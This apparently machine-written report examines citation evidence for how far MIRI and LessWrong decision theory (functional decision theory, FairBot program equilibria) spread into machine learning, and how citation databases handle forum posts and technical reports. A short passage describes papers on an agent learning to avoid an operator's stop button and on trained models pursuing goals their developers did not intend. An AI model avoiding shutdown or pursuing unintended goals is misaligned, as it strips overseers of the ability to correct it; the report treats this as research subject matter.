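# Citation evidence for the influence of MIRI and LessWrong decision theory on machine learning and game theory

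## What work is being counted, and what is claimed for it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, has pursued an unorthodox branch of it since before it changed its name from the Singularity Institute. Much of this work began on LessWrong, a discussion site that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. MIRI opened a more technical venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, in November 2014. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as people intend, followed in beta in July 2018. These dates come from the *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began.

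People dispute how far the work has spread beyond MIRI and LessWrong, and citations are the obvious evidence. No one appears to have published a count of them by venue. The available evidence is partial, consisting of general AI safety bibliographies, citation totals for single papers, and the reference lists of particular papers. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of the ideas, because other people developed several closely related ones earlier.

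### Choosing the output of a procedure

The standard entry point is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and she left before the agent's choice.

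Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot change the contents of B, so if q is the probability that B is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000 and taking B alone is worth $1,000,000q. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Taking B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

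Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking B alone, for a different reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a choice as the output of a mathematical function and say the agent should ask which output would be best. An accurate predictor must have a good model of that function. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but anyone who supposes that one gives a different answer must suppose the same of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence.

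FDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem but disagree in a case about termites from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein. An honest and accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter saying that exactly one of two things is true: either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites, which will cost her $1,000,000, and she will not pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. FDT compares the two possible outputs of her procedure over all the cases that might have arisen. Her procedure does not affect whether the house has termites, so if t is the probability of termites, a procedure that pays loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and one that refuses loses 1,000,000t. FDT therefore recommends refusing.

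FDT had two predecessors, timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory, and this report calls the three the FDT family. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) extended causal diagrams to represent the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation, which other parts of the world may also run. LessWrong's wiki entry on timeless decision theory now describes FDT as the theory's replacement. Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name.

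One of Dai's examples is a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If she starts with $100, being disposed to pay leaves her with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while being disposed to refuse leaves her with $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a loss, and according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* entry, both CDT and EDT refuse. The updateless agent pays because she chooses the policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that is best according to her prior beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies.

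Functional decision theory is weakest where the agent imagines her function giving an output that it does not in fact give. For a deterministic function, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post titled *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that if whatever follows mathematically from a supposition counts as true under it, then a mathematically false supposition makes everything true, and box B is both full and empty. MIRI's answer, in its *New paper* announcement, is that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, though MIRI concedes that nobody has worked out how to represent such reasoning formally. A theory with this gap gives an engineer little to implement, so one would expect machine learning papers to borrow its thought experiments more readily than its formulas.

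### Programs that read each other's code

MIRI's work on cooperation between programs is more concrete. It uses the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In a variant of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

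The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies score 2 each, and a player who switches to any other program scores at most 1 because the remaining copy defects. Adding even a comment to one copy destroys the cooperation, as Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

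Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in the formal system of Peano arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and let □P be the statement that a proof of P exists. By FairBot's definition, a proof of P would make P true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, □P → P. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P, so a proof of P exists and both programs cooperate.

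The pair is also an equilibrium if Peano arithmetic proves only true things. A rival program must then cooperate to get FairBot's cooperation, which earns it 2, and any other rival scores at most 1. FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove (in a slightly stronger system) that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

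Barasz and colleagues regard the exchange of source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem, and say alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. But the basic setting is older than MIRI's interest in it. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described a program that recognises its own copy in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later reproduced their result in his research on multi-agent systems. A paper is therefore no evidence of MIRI's influence if it studies program equilibrium and cites only Tennenholtz, or if it poses Newcomb's problem and cites only Nozick.

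### The corpus

The corpus consists of MIRI's papers and technical reports on decision theory, posts about it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and papers of the FDT family wherever they appeared. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that an institute worried about AI should study decision theory because passing tests is weak assurance that a system will choose well in situations its programmers never imagined, so one needs a theory of what choosing well means.

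| Work | Date | Form | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai) | August 2009 | LessWrong post | None |
| *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (Dai) | February 2010 | LessWrong post | None |
| *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky) | 2010 | Institute report | None known |
| *Robust Cooperation* (Barasz and colleagues) | January 2014 | Preprint | Workshop version |
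| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein) | 2014, extended 2015 | Technical report | Conference accepted a shorter version |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein) | March 2017 | Manuscript, then journal article | Journal |
| *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares) | October 2017 | Preprint | Rejected by a journal |

Of these, only *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in a philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, in 2020. The 2015 text by Soares and Fallenstein extends a paper accepted by the AGI-2015 conference. A version of the FairBot paper with its authors in a different order appeared at a workshop of AAAI-14, a large AI conference, according to the bibliography of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended major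 revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of revisions and the editors rejected it.

According to MIRI, the 2017 paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* grew out of material cut from a longer draft of *Functional Decision Theory*, also from 2017. An author who wants to cite functional decision theory can pick either paper, so counting citations to only one understates the attention the theory has received.

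### Kinds and purposes of citation

A citation is a reference in one work that identifies another as a source, whether in a bibliography, a footnote or a link. The identification can be wrong. *Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, credits functional decision theory to "Soares and Fallenstein, 2017", although those two wrote the 2015 paper. A human reader can still tell at once what the reference means.

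In a *direct self-citation*, the citing and cited works share an author, as when Yudkowsky and Soares cite *Timeless Decision Theory*. In a *community citation*, the works have no author in common, but the citing author has a documented tie to MIRI or the forums, such as a job, a grant, a workshop or a joint paper. Critch's use of the FairBot work is an example, since he was a research fellow at MIRI when he wrote his paper. Workshops created many such ties. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists several workshops on logical decision theory in 2015 alone.

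An *outside citation* is any other citation. A likely candidate is in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which has an appendix deriving FairBot's cooperation with itself from Löb's theorem. If the appendix cites Barasz and colleagues, that would be an outside citation as long as none of the paper's authors has such a tie. Any count of outside citations is likely to be too high, because the test relies on documented ties and people who know each other often leave no record of it.

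Citations also serve different purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares make a *passing mention* of Dai's post in a list of six earlier works with similar ideas. They also use Soares and Fallenstein as the *source of a problem*, a case in which a blackmailer starts a program that only a payment can stop. Critch's paper extends cooperation by proof search to agents with limited computing resources, so the FairBot work is a *result built on*. Schwarz's post treats FDT as a *target of criticism*. The blackmail case is both a self-citation and a substantial use, so the kind of citation does not determine its purpose.

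### What citations are asked to test

The most ambitious claim is that this work shaped research on cooperation among AI systems. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, contains a modest version of this claim, listing decision theory as one of six fields it draws on. But this credits decision theory as a whole, and MIRI's branch is a small part of it. Supporting the stronger claim would take papers on cooperation that build on results from the corpus, preferably by people with no tie to that corpus.

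Another question is whether the work has reached machine learning at all. Yudkowsky and Soares call the distinction between FDT and its rivals "particularly essential in the domain of computer science", because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. That is a reason the theory should matter to the field, but it doesn't show that anyone there has noticed it. A few outside citations would be enough evidence. The 2025 FairBot appendix is a promising sign even before anyone checks its bibliography, because Barasz and colleagues coined the program's name.

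Sceptics hold that the work stayed within one community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* opens by describing researchers worried about existential risk "building their own intellectual ecosystem" outside academia. Schwarz makes a more specific point, explaining why FDT "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy", though philosophy is neither machine learning nor game theory. People were already arguing over MIRI's citation record in 2014. If the sceptics are right, a high share of the citations should be self-citations or come from within the community, and the corpus should cite other fields far more than they cite it. This is compatible with the claim about cooperation research, because if enough of the people who study cooperation among AI systems belong to the community, MIRI's work could have shaped that field without spreading beyond that community.

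## How well can citation databases see technical reports and forum posts?

Most citation counts come from software that works best on journal articles. Much of the corpus is reports on MIRI's website and posts on discussion sites. A low count may therefore reflect the software's limits as well as a lack of interest.

A database takes three steps to count a citation. It first indexes the cited work by finding a copy and recording the title, authors and date. It then parses the citing work by locating the reference list and splitting it into separate references. Last, it matches each reference to a record. A citation that fails at any step usually isn't counted, even if it is clear to a human reader.

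### How Google Scholar counts a citation

Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for academic writing, crawls the whole web for scholarly publications, including reports and preprints, according to slides by Monica Westin of Google Scholar. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require each paper to have its own web address and to be either a web page or a searchable PDF of at most 5 MB.

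Google Scholar's software identifies a paper most reliably from meta tags, which are hidden labels in a web page's code. The tags must give at least the title, the first author's full name and the year. If any of these is missing, the software ignores the tags and uses the layout instead, taking the largest text at the top of the first page as the title and slightly smaller text next to it as the authors. Google Scholar acknowledges that this method makes mistakes, some of which keep papers out of the index.

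Google also asks authors to list references under a standard heading such as "References", number them, and write each as a formal citation without commentary. No one corrects the software's results by hand, so if it gives a paper the wrong title or author, correct references to that paper may not match its record.

Software can also fail to link a faulty reference to the correct record. The Oxford report, for example, wrongly credits functional decision theory to Soares and Fallenstein. Software that matches references by author name could link this one to another MIRI paper or to none, though matching by title might still find the right paper.

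Google Scholar also tries to group the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work so as to collect the citations to all of them, according to its *Publisher Support* page. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* states that copies on different websites, under different file names, count as one work if their content is very similar. The 2017 manuscript and 2020 journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* should therefore share one citation count.

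The FairBot paper is a harder case because its workshop version lists the authors in a different order. If the software treats the versions as separate papers, each record shows only part of the total, and adding the two numbers would double-count any paper that cites both.

### Where reports and posts drop out

These rules don't exclude self-hosted technical reports. Google Scholar tells authors that they can upload a PDF and link to it from a publications page, and that its crawlers should normally find it within several weeks. *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky published through his own institute, is the kind of document this advice is meant for.

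Google Scholar ignores tags for a PDF unless a separate web page with the abstract links to it in the prescribed way. Reports have no journal, volume or page range to help with matching, so Google asks for the institution's name and the report's number instead. If a website moves without redirecting its old addresses, its papers can disappear from the index, which is a risk for an institute that has changed its name. Google Scholar usually takes six to nine months to update a paper already in its index, and can take several years on a very large site.

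Forum posts are harder for Google Scholar to cover than technical reports. Google wants sites that consist primarily of scholarly articles, and LessWrong mixes research with essays, fiction and announcements. Its writers also tend to cite one another through links in the text, without a reference list. A search-optimisation specialist on another forum claimed in 2022 that Google treats such links as citations, but Google's own guidelines describe only references in a marked section. If the guidelines are complete, a LessWrong post that builds on Wei Dai's work and links to it adds nothing to his citation count, and much of the citing within the community is missing from the database.

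Pseudonyms cause a milder problem. The same specialist thought that Google Scholar would index posts under usernames and display those names, although Google asks for the first author's full name. Even if he is right, usernames make authors harder to recognise. Nate Soares, for example, posts on LessWrong as So8res, so a program that looks for direct self-citations by comparing author names would not connect his posts with his papers. Dai's posts do not have this problem because he writes under his own name.

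### What the other databases leave out

Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that cover selected journals, conference proceedings and books. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used both to review research on AI safety. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, required a term for AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The researchers also followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after screening.

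Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh deliberately excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from their review, and they list this as a limitation. They call the two sites "central platforms" for discussing AI safety within certain communities. Their search terms would also miss many papers on decision theory, since a paper on Newcomb's problem would rarely need to mention safety or alignment. So if functional decision theory doesn't appear in the review, that doesn't show that AI safety researchers ignore it.

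Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh took their citation counts from Google Scholar, as of 27 January 2024, so the counts can include citations from preprints and reports that their database search excluded. Switching databases is reasonable, but it means that the rules for which papers appear differ from the rules for how often they seem to be cited. According to a Stanford Law School library guide, Google Scholar's counts are often higher than those in other tools, and Google publishes no list of the sources it covers.

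Two newer databases, Semantic Scholar from the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAlex from the nonprofit OurResearch, are free to search and also assemble their records automatically. Their citation counts are not interchangeable with Google Scholar's. The simplest way to check coverage is to search every database for the titles of the same several dozen reports and posts and see how many turn up. Google Scholar recommends this kind of title search to webmasters who want to know how much of their site it covers. People can also compile a bibliography by hand, as with the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which avoids crawler errors but depends on the compilers' judgement.

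### The LSE blogs

A citation database can hold citations to a blog without indexing the blog. The London School of Economics (LSE) runs several blogs where academics summarise research and comment on policy. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, searched Scopus in June 2017 and found more than 800 journal articles or books that cited LSE blog posts, a number that had grown each year.

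The citations were spread thinly across posts. The most cited blog, on the impact of research, had more than 200 citations, while one of its most cited posts, Jason Priem's 2011 piece on how academics use Twitter, had six, from different authors. LSE academics cited the blogs most, followed by academics at Oxford, Sheffield, Manchester, Bristol and University College London. Several of the academics Arrebola interviewed read the blogs only sporadically and found posts through Twitter or word of mouth, so academics did not have to belong to a community of readers to cite a post.

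Some academics' reasons for citing blog posts would apply to LessWrong too. One geographer cited a post because a large project's results were slow to appear in journals and were available only on the blog. Another academic cited his own posts as "glorified footnotes", where he could expand on a published study.

Unlike LessWrong, however, the LSE blogs carry a university's name and have an editor who selects and revises contributions. More than 80% of the citing articles and books came from the social sciences, and citation habits in machine learning may differ. The figure of 800 also covers several blogs on many subjects, with over 7 million views in 2016, whereas the posts in the corpus cover one specialised topic. The comparison shows that scholars will cite blog posts in quantity, but it doesn't establish how many citations the decision theory posts should have received.

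Arrebola's approach would work for the forums. Searching the reference lists in Scopus for the web addresses of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would find many of the articles that cite their posts, and a person could then pick out the citations to decision theory posts. The search would miss references that give only an author and a title.

### Attempts to make forum posts citable

Forum users have known about this problem for years. In January 2023 a LessWrong user asked for an easy way to cite posts in academic papers, like the one on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. A commenter replied that generating a reference in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format, would be easy but only mildly useful. The commenter thought getting posts into Google Scholar would be more useful, but did not know how to do it.

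Gwern, a pseudonymous writer with his own website, answered that a small set of meta tags had been enough for his pages. The tags give details such as the title, author, publication date and address of the full text. He had copied them from another researcher's site and did not know which were necessary. He also periodically merges duplicate records of his work and checks search results for his name by hand, so tags alone have not given him a clean record.

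In a later request, *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer argued that the lack of a citation tool helps explain why reports for policymakers largely ignore research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He offered no data, and he thought most posts on AI were unfit to cite in such reports anyway. One reply was an offer to review and accept the code if somebody else wrote it. Another pointed out that references would sometimes show usernames instead of authors' names.

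LessWrong appears not to have built a tool for exporting citations. As of June 2026, its documentation for AI agents describes a plain-text format for posts but lists no way to export a citation. This is weak evidence, because the documentation covers the interface for programs, and the web page could have an export button that the documentation doesn't mention.

Martin Fenner (2023), writing about Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, argues that collecting metadata for blogs must be as painless as possible because they have far fewer resources than journals. Meanwhile, writers who cite these sites work out their own approach. In the 2024 thread *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student asked how to justify citing LessWrong in a dissertation on AI and law, and one person replied that he had simply cited it as a blog.

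Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, reported that Google Scholar searches had begun to return some posts from the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. The posts appeared under the wrong titles. Another commenter searched for everything from the site and found about 48 links, but Google Scholar warns that result counts for a whole site are rough estimates and that the search leaves out some versions of papers.

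People in the discussion disagreed about why the posts had appeared. The search specialist thought Google had recognised the articles as scholarly and, because the pages lacked the right tags, guessed their titles. An academic who had cited EA Forum posts in his own articles thought Google had found them through such references. Google Scholar does list some works that it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, so a post can have a record without meeting the indexing rules.

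JP Addison, who worked on the forum's software, had code for the tags ready but had not deployed it when the discussion ended. Another commenter said that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Google Scholar for some time. Some posts in the corpus may therefore have records, but others may not.

### The preprint route

Authors can avoid most of these problems by turning a post into a preprint. In August 2022 a widely read forum post urged people to put their best research on arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, because Google Scholar would then find the work and show its citations, and machine learning researchers would be more willing to cite it. A former research consultant who had summarised evidence for governments and companies added that such summaries almost always excluded anything outside Google Scholar or the publication repositories.

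The supporters had some evidence. David Manheim pointed to a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it, which grew out of a post by a MIRI researcher. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by the time he wrote. This is one favourable example, and he did not compare the paper's citations with those of the original post. The paper also included new material, so its format may not explain all of its citations.

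Turning a forum post into a preprint also takes a lot of work. Issa Rice logged 89 hours converting a post on why people work on agent foundations, the theoretical field that includes MIRI's decision theory. His co-author, Manheim, estimated that he had put in another 20 to 60 hours. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, advised against submitting work that had taken less than about 300 hours. The arXiv moderators twice rejected a post by the researcher Neel Nanda on how neural networks learn, the second time after he had it typeset as a paper. Other commenters nevertheless considered the research solid.

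The FairBot paper and *Functional Decision Theory* took this route, but Dai's 2009 and 2010 posts did not, so differences in their citation counts partly reflect format.

### Which way the errors push

| Error | Effect on the corpus's count |
|---|---|
| The database has no record of a post or report | Too low |
| The citing author links to a post without a formal reference | Too low |
| The citing author credits an idea to a later paper outside the corpus | Too low |
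| The database splits one work between two records | Too low if the reader checks only one |
| The database lists one citing paper twice | Too high |
| The count includes theses, forum posts and self-published reports | Too high as a measure of academic use |
| A language model has invented the reference | Usually too high |

Researchers may also cite a different work in the corpus from the one where they found an idea. A researcher who learned about updateless decision theory from Dai may cite Yudkowsky and Soares instead, because their work looks like a normal paper. This lowers Dai's count but not the total for the corpus. The total does fall if she cites a paper outside the corpus, or if she learned the idea in conversation and cites nothing.

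Google Scholar's broad coverage helps it find MIRI's reports and also lets it count the references in them. When one MIRI report cites another, Google Scholar can count the citation just as it would count one from a journal. Scopus and Web of Science would leave out most such citations, along with many from outsiders who publish only preprints. The sources of a high Google Scholar count therefore need checking, especially when the question is whether the work has spread beyond its own community.

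Most of the errors affecting Dai's posts lower their citation counts, because the posts are hard to index and easy to cite informally. Duplicates and citations from inside the community matter more for *Functional Decision Theory*, because it is easier to find and match.

A newer problem is that language models sometimes invent references, pairing a real author with a plausible but nonexistent title. If such a reference reaches a published paper, a database could create a record for the nonexistent work or attach the reference to a real work. Nobody knows how often this has happened to the corpus, but counts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should be largely unaffected.

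## How many citations have the main papers received?

Anyone can look up a paper's citation count on Google Scholar, but the count keeps changing and few people record it with a date. Among the corpus's seven main works, only *Functional Decision Theory* has a recorded count that is easy to find. A website that reposts the paper lists 49 citations, but it is unclear which database the figure came from, when it was recorded, or which papers it counts. The other six works may have many citations that nobody has recorded.

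Even a reliable figure of 49 would be weak evidence of how closely the citing authors had engaged with the theory. In Wikipedia's *Articles for deletion/Functional Decision Theory* (2025), editors debated whether FDT deserved its own article. One editor looked for independent, reliably published sources that discussed the theory at length and found only "passing mentions". One source, for example, only listed the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* among several theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The best candidate was a 2021 monograph on evidential decision theory, in which Ahmed calls the counterfactuals central to FDT unclear. Another editor found more sources, but many were preprints or self-published. An administrator deleted the article on 28 January 2025.

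Only three editors argued the case, and Wikipedia's rules exclude most of the preprints that Google Scholar counts. Still, what they found is consistent with 49 citations if most of those are brief or come from preprints.

### MIRI's papers on other subjects

Five papers written at or with MIRI on problems outside decision theory make a useful comparison. *Corrigibility* is about how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it as a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky from an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics.

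*Safely Interruptible Agents* addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If an operator sometimes presses a stop button and this reduces the system's reward, the system may learn to avoid the button. MIRI announced the paper in June 2016 as the work of Laurent Orseau, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, then a MIRI research associate. It was due to appear at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established academic venue.

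Two of the papers date from 2019. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, with decision theory as one of several topics. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and colleagues, considers what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal differs from the one its developers intended.

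The fifth paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), is more mathematical. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm treats each statement as a stock that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, the prices are good enough if no trading strategy that a computer could run efficiently can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This condition makes precise what it means to be sensibly uncertain about mathematics, which is related to the gap in FDT, but the paper does not settle how to reason from a mathematical falsehood.

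*Logical Induction* is the only one of the five with a recorded count. As of April 2026, the Longterm Wiki's entry *Logical Inductors* listed 39 citations for it, one of them "influential". The entry doesn't name its database, but the label suggests Semantic Scholar, which applies it to citations that its software rates as important to the citing paper. dblp lists two versions, one on arXiv and one in an online series on computational complexity, so a database could split the paper's citations between two records.

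### What the authors' totals allow

On SciSpace, a website for searching and reading research papers, MIRI's five most cited papers have 145, 135, 95, 73 and 61 citations. The site's page on MIRI also gives totals for individual authors, and these narrow down which papers the top five could be.

An author's total citations and h-index together limit how many citations any one of their papers can have. The h-index is the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Fallenstein has 93 citations and an h-index of 6, so at least six papers have six or more citations each. Leaving out the most cited one, the other five have at least 30 citations in total, so no single paper can have more than 93 − 30 = 63. In general, an author with C citations has no paper with more than C − h(h − 1).

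Fallenstein co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, *Corrigibility* and the FairBot paper by Barasz and colleagues. If SciSpace credits each paper to all its authors, none of the three can rank above fifth among MIRI's papers. Under the same assumption, *Logical Induction* can have at most 19 citations on SciSpace, because Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its five authors, has only 21 in total. That is about half of the 39 listed by the Longterm Wiki, so SciSpace's data are probably older or less complete. The most recent papers in SciSpace's yearly breakdown for MIRI date from 2020.

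The table applies this calculation to each paper, using whichever author gives the lowest ceiling.

| Work | Recorded citations | Database and date | Ceiling calculated from SciSpace totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards a New Decision Theory* | None found | – | – |
| *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* | None found | – | – |
| *Timeless Decision Theory* | None found | – | 717 |
| *Robust Cooperation* | None found | – | 63 |
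| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | None found | – | 63 |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | None found | – | 156 |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | 49 | Unknown, undated | 156 |
| *Corrigibility* | None found | – | 63 |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | None found | – | 697 |
| *Logical Induction* | 39 | Probably Semantic Scholar, April 2026 | 19 |
| *Embedded Agency* | None found | – | 119 |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | None found | – | 122 |

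These ceilings are not estimates of the actual citation counts, and those for *Timeless Decision Theory* and *Safely Interruptible Agents* are so high that they rule out almost nothing. All the ceilings also depend on SciSpace's author profiles, which are untidy. Fallenstein has a second profile under the spelling "Benya", with 56 citations, and the calculation would miss any paper filed under a third spelling.

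Soares's total of 212 citations for 15 papers is more informative. He is an author of *Functional Decision Theory*, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, *Corrigibility* and *Logical Induction*. If his profile is complete, these five papers together have at most 212 citations on SciSpace. The institute's top two papers have 280 between them, so at least one of those is not his. *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's 2010 report, is the only decision theory work in the table that could be that paper.

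Other authors have much higher totals. Armstrong has 1,003 citations, Joshua Fox 945, Yudkowsky 759 and Bill Hibbard 634. Of the four, only Yudkowsky wrote any of the corpus's main papers. The totals also seem to cover whole careers, since Armstrong's profile has 53 papers, more than twice the 25 that SciSpace lists by year for the whole institute.

MIRI's citations in machine learning may come mostly from its papers on subjects other than decision theory. The totals make this plausible but don't establish it, because they don't separate citations by field, and some of MIRI's most cited work, such as its general writing on the risks of AI, may be about neither decision theory nor machine learning. Another reason to expect this is that *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which has a co-author at DeepMind, addresses a problem reinforcement learning researchers already recognise and uses their vocabulary,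 while they would first need to care about a dispute in philosophy to take an interest in *Functional Decision Theory*.

### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

The fullest attempt to count citations for AI safety research is the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on a very large scale), which Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in 2020. They wanted to help donors judge organisations by their research, and to give others a base for a regularly updated review of the field.

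Their first criterion for including a paper is that it must be motivated by the problem of making transformative AI go well and contribute something to solving it. They leave out papers that someone would probably have written without that concern. They use this rule mainly to keep the list manageable, since far too many papers are merely relevant to safety. A paper does not have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers work in places where colleagues would find that odd.

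To be included, a work must also have real content on safety and be written for researchers, not the public. The quality bar is low, and anything on arXiv would pass. Blog posts need some standing in the community, which the compilers admit is subjective. They generally accept work on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI, and they count philosophy about Newcomb's problem as technical safety research when it bears directly on the design of such systems. MIRI's decision theory work therefore qualifies regardless of how often it is cited.

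Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of conventionally formatted research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that work at least partly on safety, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. This came to about 360 items. The database also has about 570 others, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, but its coverage of these is patchy and the main analysis excludes them.

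That restriction leaves only *Functional Decision Theory* and *Cheating Death in Damascus* from the corpus table. *Timeless Decision Theory*, the FairBot paper and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* are too old for the analysis, and Dai's posts are both too old and in the wrong format. Four of the five comparison papers fall within the period, and *Corrigibility* narrowly misses it. Even complete totals from the database would therefore understate the share of MIRI's citations that comes from decision theory.

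The counts come from Google Scholar. Riedel and Deibel collected them with an add-on for the reference manager Zotero and filled in missing numbers by hand. They also corrected a couple of counts after noticing that the add-on had confused one paper with another. The add-on retrieves only the total, without the dates of the citing papers, so the database cannot show whether interest in a paper was growing or fading.

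To compare organisations, each paper's citations were divided equally among all the organisations associated with it. A paper usually counted as associated with an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. For example, a paper associated with both DeepMind and MIRI that had 90 citations would give each of them 45, regardless of who did most of the work. MIRI would therefore get only part of the credit for *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

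Riedel and Deibel published the totals by organisation as charts and did not state MIRI's number in their discussion. The totals differed so much that they added enlarged versions of the charts to show detail. They also released the data as a spreadsheet, so anyone could add up MIRI's total, but it would include everything the institute published, not only decision theory.

They called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". At best, they wrote, citations measure how much people discuss a paper, and they compared this to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important ones. Papers at the edge of the subject, such as those related to self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking.

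Riedel and Deibel also found the 2020 data puzzling, because conventionally formatted technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Delays in finding new papers, the pandemic and a shift towards blog posts could each explain part of the drop, and Riedel and Deibel did not choose among these explanations. MIRI's output also had a more specific cause, as by then the institute no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries in the database were papers it had first released as preprints years earlier.

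Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected that selecting papers by organisation had skewed the list. The list included AugMix, which has Dan Hendrycks as first author and co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year. That paper, on how well image classifiers work on corrupted images, had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 ranking by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought this would hurt junior PhD students most. He acknowledged a personal interest, because he had worked with some of the people whose papers were missing.

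Riedel answered that the bias favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, because small organisations were more likely to answer his emails. He also doubted that Hendrycks's papers met the criterion on motivation. Steinhardt replied that many of the DeepMind papers on the list would fail it too, and Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them.

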